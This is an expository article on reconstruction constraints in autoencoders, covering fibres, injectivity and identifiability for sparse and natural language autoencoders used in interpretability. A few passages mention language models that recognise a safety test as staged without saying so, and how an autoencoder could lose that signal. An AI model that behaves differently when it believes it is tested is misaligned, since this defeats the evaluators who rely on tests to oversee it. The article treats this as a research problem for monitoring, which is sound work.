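# Reconstruction constraints in autoencoders and why a decoder can map many latent codes to one activation

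## Activations, latent codes and what it means to identify them

An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into an intermediate description, called a latent code, and rebuilds the input from that code alone. Training adjusts the network to make the rebuilt version closer to the original. The requirement that the code contain enough information to rebuild the input is called a reconstruction constraint. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, use autoencoders to turn a network's internal numbers into something a person can read, and they often take a good reconstruction as a sign that the code is a good reading. But if several codes produce the same reconstruction, researchers can't use its quality to choose among them.

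### Activations

A language model takes in words, computes long lists of numbers, and puts out words. Anthropic's post for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), compares these lists to neural activity in a brain. An activation, written x, is the list, or vector, that the model computes at one layer for one position in its input. It often has thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom means much by itself. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the superposition hypothesis that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Each number would then blend many features, so a reader needs another description that separates them.

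Much of the practical interest in reading activations comes from safety testing. Anthropic tests its models in simulated situations where they could do something harmful, and recent models sometimes write that the situation looks staged. A model might also represent this internally without writing it, in which case behaving well in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The transcript cannot show whether this has happened, but the activations might if somebody could read them.

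Nobody knows what a given activation encodes, so nobody can check a proposed description against a correct one. Anthropic instead has a second model rebuild the activation from the description, and counts the description as good if the rebuilt activation is accurate.

### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction loss

An autoencoder's encoder, f, maps an activation x to a code z. Its decoder, g, maps codes back to activations, so encoding x and then decoding the result gives g(f(x)). If the code were as large as the input, the network could simply copy the input (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). Designers therefore restrict the code, traditionally by making it shorter than the input. Work on language models most often uses two other restrictions.

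A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, so its code is a long vector with nearly all entries zero. He et al. trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions, aiming for an average of 80 or 160 active directions per activation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses a passage of English as the code. One adapted copy of the language model, the activation verbalizer (AV), writes the passage, and another, the activation reconstructor (AR), turns it back into a vector.

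Both methods train on a reconstruction loss, which penalizes the distance between x and g(f(x)). The usual choice is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries, averaged over many activations. SAE training commonly adds a second penalty on the number or size of the non-zero entries in the latent code f(x).

A raw squared error is hard to interpret, because it depends on how large and how varied the activations were to begin with. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the autoencoder with a lazy rival that ignores its input and always answers with the mean activation x̄:

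FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, the lazy rival scores 0, and anything worse than the lazy rival comes out negative. Take four activations of two numbers each, and two imaginary autoencoders, A and B:

| Activation | Lazy rival | Autoencoder A | Autoencoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
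| (1, 5) | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (2, 5) |
| (3, 5) | (2, 3) | (3, 4) | (2, 5) |
| **Average squared error** | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Predicting the mean misses every activation by 1 in the first number and by 2 in the second, for a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Autoencoder A gets the first number right and misses the second by 1, so its FVE is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Autoencoder B also has an FVE of 0.8, but it loses the first number entirely and reconstructs (1, 1) and (3, 1) as the same vector. A's reconstructions of the four activations are all different. FVE measures how much of the variation an autoencoder preserves, but not which part.

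Similarly, in real models, He et al. found that the number of active entries had only a limited effect on FVE. But SAEs with more active entries generally preserved the language model's performance better when it ran on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals. Fraser-Taliente et al. report an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. In practice, "decodes to the right activation" therefore means "decodes to something about as close as the method gets".

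### Injective maps and fibres

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. For example, if a cloakroom gives every coat its own ticket number, the map from coats to numbers is injective, and each ticket identifies exactly one coat.

A supermarket till maps a basket of goods to a total, and many baskets cost ten euros. The set of all inputs that a map sends to one output is the fibre over that output, so the fibre over ten euros contains every basket with that total. A map is injective exactly when no fibre has more than one member, so the till's map is not injective.

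Each code decodes to exactly one activation, but an activation determines only a fibre, the set of all codes that decode to it. The encoder returns one member of that set, perhaps the same one every time. That consistency is a property of the encoder, and the other codes in the fibre still decode to the same activation.

The number of codes that decode to one activation depends on which codes are counted. An SAE's format allows any sparse vector, and an NLA's allows any text, but the encoder produces far fewer codes. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan et al., 2023) defines this smaller set as the codes that the encoder can output on the training data. A decoder can map many of the allowed codes to the same activation and still map each code its encoder produces to a different one.

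### Two models with different codes and the same reconstructions

Even with an injective decoder, the codes are not uniquely determined, because a different encoder and decoder could produce the same outputs. Lachapelle and colleagues give the simplest version of the argument. If v is any invertible transformation of the codes, we can replace each code z with v⁻¹(z) and the decoder g with g∘v, which applies v first and then g. The new output is g(v(v⁻¹(z))) = g(z), so the outputs stay the same even though the codes have changed.

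Suppose one model summarises weather readings with the code (20, 60), for a temperature of 20 degrees and a humidity of 60 per cent. A second model stores the sum and the difference, (80, −40), and its decoder first recovers the original pair, so the two models reconstruct equally well. Someone who had learned from the first model that entry one is the temperature would misread the second model's code. Which model has the proper code could not be determined from any amount of weather data.

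Latent codes are identifiable when the data and the training objective determine them, up to a stated set of harmless changes. Reconstruction alone does not guarantee this. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) describes training runs that are equally valid under their objective but differ in structure and interpretation. Further constraints can narrow the range of solutions, but according to Quellec, whether they narrow it enough depends on the process behind the data, the class of models and which solutions are treated as equivalent.

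### Agreement between runs, and agreement with the truth

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people call "identifiability". Statistical identifiability means that if f and f′ are the encoders from any two independent training runs that reach the lowest possible loss, some permitted change h, such as a reordering, makes f(x) and h(f′(x)) differ by no more than a small tolerance ε on practically all the data. Structural identifiability replaces the second encoder with u(x), the factors that generated x, so each run's codes must match those factors to within ε after a permitted change.

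A parameter can be statistically identifiable even if the model doesn't recover the true structure. In a textbook example, a quantity follows a curve, and several analysts each fit a straight line to plenty of data from it. They will all arrive at the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable, but none of them has recovered the curve. Nelson and colleagues trace the two meanings of identifiability to two disciplines. In mathematical statistics, the question is whether different parameter values always imply different distributions of data. In econometrics, Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in a 1950 paper whether only one underlying structure could have produced what people observe, which assumes that a true structure exists.

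Training runs that all land near the truth also land near one another, given a mild limit on the permitted changes, but runs can also agree on something false. Agreement is therefore the weaker property, and anyone can test it by training twice and comparing the results. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) observe in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that structural identifiability is impossible to evaluate without a list of the true concepts inside a language model, which nobody has. Disagreement between runs counts against both properties, but agreement doesn't establish structural identifiability.

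Earlier experiments, which form the background to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations can learn substantially different features when only the random seed changes.

### Which differences do not count

No sensible comparison demands that two codes match number for number. Three kinds of difference are normally forgiven.

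- **Order.** Nothing in the data says that a feature should sit in position 17 and not in position 4,000, so two runs may list the same features differently.
- **Sign.** Nelson and colleagues ask whether a model should record an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left. Either will do, and the choice flips the sign of the entry.
- **Scale.** If one model's entry is always twice another's and its decoder responds half as strongly, the two differ only in their units.

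In each case, an entry of one code still corresponds to one entry of the other, so what someone has learned about a feature still applies once the labels are matched. The sum-and-difference code has no such correspondence, because each of its entries mixes two of the original ones.

The list of differences to ignore is a convention, and particular methods shorten it. Fixing the length of every dictionary direction rules out rescaling, and forbidding negative code entries, as most SAEs do, rules out sign flips. Under the definition for SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, two solutions count as the same only if they differ in nothing but order and sign.

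Other definitions allow more transformations, and the result can depend heavily on which ones they allow. Nelson and colleagues compared the internal representations of two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained separately on the same data. When only reordering of entries was allowed, the average gap was 0.382 of the diameter of the representation space. Allowing rotations, reflections and a common rescaling reduced it to 0.206, and allowing any linear transformation reduced it to 0.175. A rotation is harmless to someone who cares only about how far apart two inputs lie, but not to someone who wants to read each entry as a feature, because rotations mix entries, as the weather code did.

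### Whether the code is the only one

A code that decodes to the right activation may not be the only one that does, for two separate reasons. A single decoder may map several codes to the same activation, placing them in one fibre, or several encoder-decoder pairs may reconstruct equally well with different codes. Settling one issue does not settle the other. The second weather model, for example, has an injective decoder but is still one of infinitely many equivalent models. Conversely, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reach the same accuracy with different sparse codes, so even runs that agree on the dictionary may disagree about which features are active.

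When the codes are texts, the word "identify" can mislead. Šekrst and Geld argue that an NLA's text can identify an activation without describing it truly, meaning that the text is enough to pick out the vector, much as a shelf mark picks out a library book without revealing its plot. In this sense, the code determines the activation. Identifiability concerns whether the activation determines its code, which does not follow from the code determining the activation.

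*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured something close to this gap on one released NLA. It treated the AV's own explanation as the true account of each activation and used the AR to test which of two texts gave a reconstruction closer to the original vector. The true account gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent rewrite of the true account with a single claim made false, the true account was closer 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. There were only 35 such cases and the standard error was 6.7 points, so the true account's real advantage could be larger or close to zero.

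## How a decoder comes to map many codes to one activation

A decoder can map many codes to one activation even when training goes well. The number of code entries sometimes guarantees this before training, and otherwise it depends on what the decoder learns. The decoders below are small enough to check by hand.

### Codes with more entries than the activation

A decoder that adds the two entries of its code, g(z1, z2) = z1 + z2, maps (3, 0), (1, 2) and (−97, 100) all to 3. The fibre over 3, meaning the set of codes that decode to 3, is the line z1 + z2 = 3. Two codes on that line can be arbitrarily far apart.

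Moving along the line means adding some multiple of (1, −1), which decodes to 0. For any linear decoder g(z) = Wz, the codes that decode to zero form the null space of W. If n is in the null space, then W(z + n) = Wz + Wn = Wz, so adding n to a code doesn't change the activation. Each fibre is therefore a shifted copy of the null space.

Suppose codes have K entries and activations have N. The outputs of W span at most N independent directions. The dimension of the null space is K minus the number of directions spanned, so it is at least K − N. With 16,000 code entries and 4,000 activation entries, there are at least 12,000 independent ways to change a code without changing the activation it decodes to. Most of these changes would make thousands of entries non-zero, and an SAE's sparsity rule excludes such codes.

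When K exceeds N, a nonlinear decoder also maps some different codes to the same output, as long as it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the code makes only a small change in the output. For two code entries and one output, suppose that code a decodes to 0, code b decodes to 1, and two paths from a to b meet only at their ends. The output changes continuously from 0 to 1 along each path, so each path contains a code that decodes to 0.5, and these two codes are different because the paths share only a and b. The general result follows from a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912.

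This argument requires the decoder to be continuous. A discontinuous decoder could interleave the digits of its two entries, so that (0.12, 0.34) becomes 0.1324, and anyone could read both entries back from the single output. With the second entry at 0.5, moving the first from 0.1999 to 0.2 makes this decoder's output jump from about 0.159 to 0.25. The neural networks used as decoders are almost always continuous, and a continuous decoder can't do this.

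The number of latent dimensions matters when people need to interpret the codes. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (Letzelter, Courrier et al., 2026) sorts patients into groups by how their health develops. Its proof that the data determine the groups requires a decoder that is continuous and injective, meaning that it never maps two codes to the same output. Such a decoder is possible only if there are at least as many measured markers as latent dimensions.

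The network under study may itself have too few dimensions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou (2026) studies when networks trained on labelled data recover the latent variables behind it. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as latent variables, the best encoders are linear in those variables. With fewer dimensions, identifiability generically fails and the encoders become nonlinear.

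### Entries that the decoder ignores

A decoder that ignores part of the code maps many codes to one activation, however many outputs it has. For example, g(z1, z2) = z1 ignores z2, so it maps (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −40) to 5. The decoder g(z1, z2) = (z1, 2z1, z1²) has three outputs for two code entries, but it also ignores z2. In variational autoencoders, the decoder can end up ignoring the whole code, which is called posterior collapse.

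A trained decoder will more often nearly ignore an entry than ignore it completely. For example, g(z1, z2) = (z1, 0.001 × z2) is injective, because multiplying the exact second output by 1,000 recovers z2. But raising z2 from 0 to 10 moves the output by only 0.01. If the autoencoder's reconstructions are typically off by 0.1, codes with the same z1 and any z2 between 0 and 10 are equally good for practical purposes. They form something like a fibre with a tolerance, even though each true fibre contains a single code.

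### Decoders that fold the code space

The decoder g(z) = z² has one code entry and one output, and the output depends on the entry. It still maps both 2 and −2 to 4, because squaring discards the sign. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As a decoder, it would map −1, −7 and −5,000 to the same activation, zero.

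These two folds differ in how many activations they affect. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) uses a condition called weak injectivity. It requires that every fibre around at least one output contain a single code, and that the outputs with infinitely many codes form a negligible set (one of measure zero). Squaring fails the first part because every positive output has two codes. The ReLU satisfies both parts because 0 is the only output with more than one code, even though half of all possible codes decode to 0.

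A curved decoder can cause a related problem even when it is injective. Let g(z) = (cos z, sin z) for angles z from 0 up to, but not including, 360 degrees. Each code decodes to a different point on a circle. If the activation is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, every decoded point is at distance 1 from it, so all codes are equally good.

Hauschultz, Palm and colleagues studied such ties in *Is an encoder within reach?* (2022). For a given decoder, the best possible encoder returns the code whose output lies nearest to x. With a nonlinear decoder, some inputs may have several such codes, and an ordinary encoder returns one of them without indicating that there are others. To gauge how common this might be, Hauschultz and colleagues estimated how far an input can be from the decoder's surface and still be guaranteed to have only one nearest point on it.

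When the test was applied to an autoencoder that compressed photographs of celebrities from 12,288 numbers to 128, almost all the validation images lay further from the surface than the safe distance. These images were therefore not guaranteed a unique best code, though each may still have had one. Comparing the dimensions would not have revealed this risk, because the decoder had 96 times as many outputs as code entries.

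### More texts than activations anyone can tell apart

An NLA's code is a text, so there is no K to compare with N, but we can count the possible texts. Suppose a language model's vocabulary has 131,072 (2^17) tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then there are 2^(17n) texts of n tokens. If an activation has 4,096 entries, stored in 16 bits each, there are at most 2^65,536 different activations. Texts of 3,856 tokens outnumber these activations, so at least two of those texts must decode to the same activation.

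An explanation that long would be unusual, but the count of activations is also far too high, because reconstructions are much less accurate than 16 bits. If the error left only two distinguishable levels per entry, there would be 2^4,096 distinguishable activations, fewer than the number of possible 241-token texts.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, seem to prove the opposite. Their theorem covers the map from a prompt to the model's internal state at the last token. Since an NLA's decoder, the AR, is an adapted language model, one would expect something similar to hold for it. The proof has three steps:

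1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. For the usual smooth components, this function is so regular (real-analytic) that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights by hand that separate the two prompts.
3. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the prompts collide, and gradient descent can't squeeze a spread-out distribution of weights onto so thin a set.

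They also ran billions of collision tests on six language models and found no collisions.

Both arguments are correct, but they are about different things. The theorem treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, and even a tiny interval contains infinitely many real numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out, when discussing the theorem, that computers round these numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues themselves list non-smooth components and rounding to coarse values as ways to produce collisions.

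Rounding is probably the smaller issue for an NLA, though. Injectivity guarantees that two texts give different vectors, but the vectors may be too close together for the difference to matter. The collision tests used a threshold of one millionth, which is tiny next to the reconstruction errors of NLAs. The activation x also comes from the original model, not the AR, so usually no text decodes to it exactly. Many texts may come about equally close, like the points on the circle. Denamganaï's results with slightly falsified explanations suggest that this happens in practice.

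### Why the activation cannot choose within a fibre

Suppose someone has an activation and two codes that decode to it, z and z′, and wants to know which is right. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a code after seeing the activation:

p(z | x) ∝ p(z) × p(x | z)

The first factor, the prior, is how probable the code was beforehand. The second, the likelihood, is how strongly the code predicts the observed activation. A code affects the prediction only through what it decodes to, so z and z′ have the same likelihood. Dividing one posterior probability by the other cancels it:

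p(z | x) / p(z′ | x) = p(z) / p(z′)

If (3, 0) was twice as probable as (1, 2) before the activation was observed, it is still twice as probable afterwards. The activation rules out codes in other fibres but doesn't change the relative probabilities of codes in the same fibre.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the posterior over codes equals the prior if and only if every code has the same likelihood, which is the extreme case. The same cancellation applies to the smaller set of codes within a single fibre. Wang et al. also note that a nearly constant likelihood leaves the posterior nearly equal to the prior, which covers the decoder that multiplied an entry by 0.001.

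*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) splits the unknowns into an identified part β and a remaining part γ, and gives the result μ(γ | x, β) = μ(γ | β). For a decoder, β would be the fibre and γ the position within it. Once the fibre is known, the data x add no information about the position.

Observing an activation changes the probabilities of the individual latent entries, but how they change depends on the prior. Suppose z1 and z2 have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder adds them. An activation of 3 determines only their sum, and the prior determines how that sum is divided between them in the expected code. With these priors, observing the activation moves the expected code from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5). If the prior variance of z1 were 4 instead of 1, the expected code would be (2.4, 0.6).

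More data of the same kind would not help either. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) estimate a mean from n noisy measurements, each with variance 1. With a prior variance of τ², the posterior variance is 1/(1/τ² + n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. But in the sum decoder with equal priors, the variance of z1 never drops below 1/2, even if the sum is known exactly.

Any choice within the fibre must therefore come from a prior or some other added rule. Three common rules give three different answers for the activation 3:

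| Rule | Codes it selects |
|---|---|
| Fewest non-zero entries | (3, 0) and (0, 3), tied |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | Every code on the segment from (3, 0) to (0, 3) |
| Smallest sum of squares | (1.5, 1.5) |

A rule for choosing among the codes might be a good one if there is reason to think the network works the way the rule assumes, for instance that it uses few features at a time, but that reason can't come from the activation itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that non-identifiability is a common cause of many failures in the field, and recommends showing the whole set of equivalent explanations instead of an arbitrary one. For the sum decoder, this would mean reporting "z1 + z2 = 3".

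If we decode two codes in the same fibre and insert the results into the language model, the model behaves exactly the same way for both, because the rest of the model receives g(z) and not z. This experiment therefore can't tell the codes apart. The evidence has to come from something other than the decoded activation, such as the text the model was reading.

### An example with sarcasm and hostility

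Imagine a researcher who studies how a language model processes online comments. The codes have two entries, which the researcher has labelled "sarcasm" and "hostility", and the decoder adds them. The model reads "Brilliant work, as always" and computes the activation 3. Here are four codes that reconstruct it perfectly, along with what happens if the researcher then sets hostility to zero to find out what it was doing:

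| Code (sarcasm, hostility) | Natural reading | Decodes to | Decodes to, with hostility set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Teasing, with no ill will | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | Mostly an attack, with some irony | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | A plain attack | 3 | 0 |
| (−97, 100) | Extreme hostility and the reverse of sarcasm | 3 | −97 |

The four codes give contradictory interpretations, and a perfect reconstruction isn't evidence for one over another. The last code might look absurd enough to discard, and an SAE restricted to nonnegative entries would exclude it, but the other three would remain.

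The editing experiment can't show whether the model treats the comment as hostile, because the result depends on which code the encoder picked. If the encoder returned (3, 0), removing hostility would have no effect, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't treat the comment as hostile. If it returned (0, 3), removing hostility would wipe out the whole activation, and the opposite conclusion would seem just as well supported. Editing the code from (3, 0) to (0, 3) would change its interpretation from a joke to an attack without changing anything in the model.

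A small change in the activation can also produce a misleadingly large change in the code. An encoder could return (2.99, 0) for the activation 2.99 and (0, 3.01) for 3.01. The researcher would report that the model had switched from representing a joke to representing an attack, even though the activation had barely changed.

Now suppose the decoder ignores hostility, so that g(sarcasm, hostility) = sarcasm, while the encoder still sets the hostility entry high whenever the comment contains insults. The entry then contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and the researcher would be wrong to credit it with a part in the model's behaviour. The label would still look excellent, because the comments with the highest values could all be abusive. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar mistake with probes, which are small classifiers that predict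 a concept from an activation. Many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions in the activation, so their accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any.

Changing one entry of the code at a time and checking whether the decoded activation changes will detect an entry that the decoder ignores. It won't detect the trade-off in the sum decoder, where changing either entry alone changes the output. Detecting that trade-off requires changing several entries together.

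Reading codes is somewhat safer than editing them. Suppose the encoder always makes hostility twice as large as sarcasm, so that it returns (1, 2) for the activation 3 and (2, 4) for the activation 6. Each of its codes then decodes to a different activation, as good reconstruction requires, so no two of them lie in the same fibre. But setting hostility to zero in (1, 2) gives (1, 0), which this encoder never produces, so a researcher who edits codes has to consider all the codes in a fibre, not only the encoder's. The two-to-one ratio also comes from the encoder, and the activations give no evidence that the model divides sharp remarks into one part sarcasm and two parts hostility.

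### When a large fibre does no harm

It can be harmless for several codes to decode to the same activation. If "The speaker is being sarcastic" and "The remark is meant sarcastically" do so, the activation can't determine which sentence is its explanation, but this doesn't matter to a reader because the two sentences mean essentially the same thing.

Let m(z) be what a reader concludes from the code z. A fibre, the set of codes that the decoder g maps to one activation, is harmless if m has the same value for every code in it, and harmful otherwise. If all the fibres are harmless, the activation determines the conclusion even when it doesn't determine the code, because every code that decodes to that activation leads to the same conclusion. That is, m(z) = r(g(z)) for some function r. A reader therefore doesn't strictly need an injective decoder.

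Whether a fibre is harmful depends on what someone wants to learn from the code. With the sum decoder, they can add the two entries to find out whether a comment has a sharp edge, and every code in the fibre will give the same answer, but they can't tell from the sum whether the comment is hostile. With the squaring decoder, 2 and −2 are equivalent if only the entry's size matters, but opposites if its sign records whether a speaker is for or against something.

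A reader with a coarse question can therefore tolerate larger fibres (sets of codes that decode to the same activation) than a reader with a fine one. Similarly, a definition of identifiability specifies which differences to ignore, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that ignoring fewer of them generally requires stronger assumptions.

When the codes are texts, similar wording does not show that a fibre is harmless. "The user is probably testing the model" and "The user is probably not testing the model" differ by one word. If a decoder mapped both to nearly the same vector, a safety researcher could not use the autoencoder to find out whether the model had noticed the test.

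## What a reconstruction loss forces and what it leaves free

Good reconstruction makes some collisions between codes impossible, while others leave the reconstruction loss unchanged. A short proof separates the two.

### What perfect reconstruction proves

Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs every activation in the data perfectly, so that g(f(x)) = x.

1. If the encoder gave two activations x and x′ the same code, decoding that code would have to give both x and x′. A decoder returns one output per code, so x = x′. The encoder therefore never merges two activations.
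2. Take two codes that the encoder produces, z = f(x) and z′ = f(x′), and suppose they decode to the same activation. Since g(z) = x and g(z′) = x′, it follows that x = x′. The encoder returns one code per activation, so z = z′.

Perfect reconstruction makes the decoder injective on the encoder's range, which is the set of codes that the encoder produces on the data, but not necessarily on other codes. For example, let the encoder be f(x) = (x, 0) and the decoder be g(z1, z2) = z1 + z2. Reconstruction is perfect, and no two codes with a second entry of 0 decode to the same number, but (1, 2) and (3, 0) both decode to 3.

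We could also replace the decoder with z1 + 1,000 × z2, or with z1 − z2², and reconstruction would stay perfect. The three decoders differ only on codes where z2 is not 0, and the loss is never computed on those codes. In general, the fibre over an activation in the data contains exactly one code from the encoder's range and any number of codes from outside it.

If the encoder gives two different activations the same code, the decoder reconstructs at least one of them incorrectly, so the loss always rises. The decoder can map two codes to the same activation without raising the loss, unless the encoder uses both codes.

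If reconstruction is perfect and the encoder uses every allowed code, the decoder must be injective. A decoder can't be injective if it is continuous and codes have more entries than activations, or if the codes are texts. In those cases, perfect reconstruction requires the encoder to leave some codes unused.

Unused codes are a familiar problem in variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders return a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. A VAE generates new data by decoding codes drawn from a fixed prior distribution. *CoVAE* (2025) describes "prior holes", regions of the prior that don't decode to realistic data because the encoder's codes don't match the prior. *LDC-VAE* (2021) explains that the decoder was never trained on codes from those regions.

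### When reconstruction is only approximate

Suppose the reconstruction error ‖x − g(f(x))‖ is at most e for every activation. If x and x′ share the code z, both lie within e of g(z), so

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − g(z)‖ + ‖g(z) − x′‖ ≤ 2e

Only activations within 2e of each other can share a code. No smaller bound works in general, because if activations 1 and 3 share a code that decodes to 2, each has an error of 1 and they are 2 apart.

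The same argument shows that if two of the encoder's codes decode to the same point, they come from activations within 2e of each other, but it doesn't limit how different the codes are. In the example with online comments, an encoder could assign (3, 0), a joke, to the activation 2.9 and (0, 3), an attack, to 3.1. The decoder would map both to 3, with an error of 0.1. Perfect reconstruction would rule this out, but even a small error allows the encoder to produce codes that have different meanings and decode to the same point.

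Autoencoders also train on average error, which is a weaker requirement than limiting the error on every activation. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances 99 and 1, and the code has room for one number. The encoder can store the first, and the decoder can fill in the second with its mean. The average squared error is then 1 out of a total variance of 100, so the FVE is 0.99. With a linear encoder and decoder, no one-number code does better.

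The lost number might be the one a researcher needs. Suppose it is +1 when a language model has detected that it is being tested and −1 otherwise, and the two values are equally common. Its variance is then 1, so this autoencoder would discard it completely and still score 0.99.

The average error still limits the error on most activations. If the average squared error is 1, at most 1% of activations can have a squared error of 100 or more, since a larger share would alone push the average above 1. The rest have errors below 10, so any two of them that share a code are less than 20 apart. In this example, that limit rules out very little, because 20 is about two standard deviations of the larger number and twenty of the smaller.

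### Encoders that choose codes at random

The proof applies to an encoder that returns one code per activation. A random encoder draws a code from a distribution q(z | x), and the loss averages over the draws. Perfect reconstruction then requires g(z) = x for every code the encoder might draw for x, except for a set of codes with probability zero.

If a random encoder sometimes draws (3, 0) for the activation 3, sometimes (1, 2) and sometimes (0, 3), the decoder must map all three codes to 3. A deterministic encoder uses only one code per activation, so the decoder must map each code in use to a different output. In both cases, reconstruction prevents different activations from sharing a code, since a code used for both 3 and 4 would be decoded incorrectly for at least one of them.

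Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an NLA's AV can write different texts for the same activation. The more accurately the AR reconstructs the activation from each text, the closer those reconstructions must be to each other. This is harmless if the texts are paraphrases, but the loss would be the same if they contradicted each other.

A VAE's encoder usually samples each code from a normal distribution, which gives every region of the code space some probability. The code distributions for any two activations therefore overlap, so perfect reconstruction is impossible unless the spread is zero. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) studies the limit in which a VAE becomes nearly deterministic, and proves that the best encoder's mean code then approaches the inverse of the decoder. In that limit, the mapping to the mean code and the decoder undo each other, as in an ordinary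 autoencoder with perfect reconstruction.

### Editing a code by hand

Editing a code, as in the example with online comments, often results in one that the encoder cannot produce from any input. The reconstruction score doesn't measure what the decoder does with such a code.

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) discuss steering a language model by training an autoencoder on its activations, shifting one concept in the code and decoding the result into a new activation. They argue that this activation needn't reflect the intended change unless the code captures the concepts, which reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee. They also note that the objective doesn't constrain their encoder on inputs that the data can't produce.

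*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) measured reconstruction on combinations missing from the training data. The images showed two shapes on a black background, and the code had a separate block of entries, called a slot, for each shape. The training images covered every position, size and colour of each shape, but only a narrow strip of the possible combinations. Slot Attention, an existing model, reconstructed images from the strip with an R² of 0.99 (a score like FVE, where 1 is perfect), but scored only 0.71 on new combinations. The code for a new combination lies outside the range even though each slot's values appeared in training, much like a code in which a researcher has replaced one entry.

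An edit is safer if it leads to a code that the encoder could produce itself. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, took existing image encoders and trained decoders to rebuild the images from their codes. To find an edit that swaps red and blue, they swapped the colours in a set of images, encoded both versions, and fitted a matrix that maps the original codes to the colour-swapped ones. When they applied the matrix to an image's code and decoded the result, the colours changed as intended. Both codes in each pair used to fit the matrix were real encoder outputs, so the edited codes were likely to stay close to the encoder's range. However, researchers must first know how to make the change in the input, which is easy for colours and harder for something like hostility.

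### From code to activation and back to code

Another remedy is to decode a code z, encode the result, and compare f(g(z)) with z. If f(g(z)) = z for every code in some set S, the decoder is injective on S, because two codes with the same decoded activation would also have the same re-encoded code. If f(g(z)) is instead within d of z for every code in S, any two codes in S that share an activation are within 2d of each other. The ordinary reconstruction loss doesn't limit how far apart such codes can be.

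If reconstruction is perfect, checking that f(g(z)) = z adds information only when the check includes codes outside the encoder's range. Any code z = f(x) inside the range passes automatically, because g(z) = x and so f(g(z)) = f(x) = z. For the decoder that adds its two entries, the code (1, 2) fails the check because it decodes to 3, which the encoder maps to (3, 0).

If g(z) is an activation in the data and reconstruction is perfect, a mismatch between z and f(g(z)) means that two different codes decode to the same activation. But if g(z) is unlike anything in the data, the mismatch may only mean that the encoder handles it badly. When the codes are texts, an exact comparison would also penalize harmless paraphrases, so it would be better to compare what a reader concludes from each text.

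Because real reconstructions are imperfect, encoding a decoder's output may not return the original code, even for codes the encoder uses. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues found in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) that ordinary VAEs don't reliably map the decoder's own samples back to the codes that generated them. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a coloured handwritten digit, the image drifted. They attribute this to the finite training data, since training doesn't control how the encoder treats any other input.

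When the decoder adds noise, some mismatch between the original code and the one the encoder returns is normal. Suppose a code z has a standard normal prior and decodes to z plus noise with variance 0.25. The best encoder multiplies its input by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so a code of 2 comes back as 1.6 on average. This shrinkage disappears as the noise goes to zero. But with the decoder that adds two entries, (3, 0) comes back as almost exactly (1.5, 1.5) even as the noise goes to zero, because the sum doesn't preserve how the total was split between the entries.

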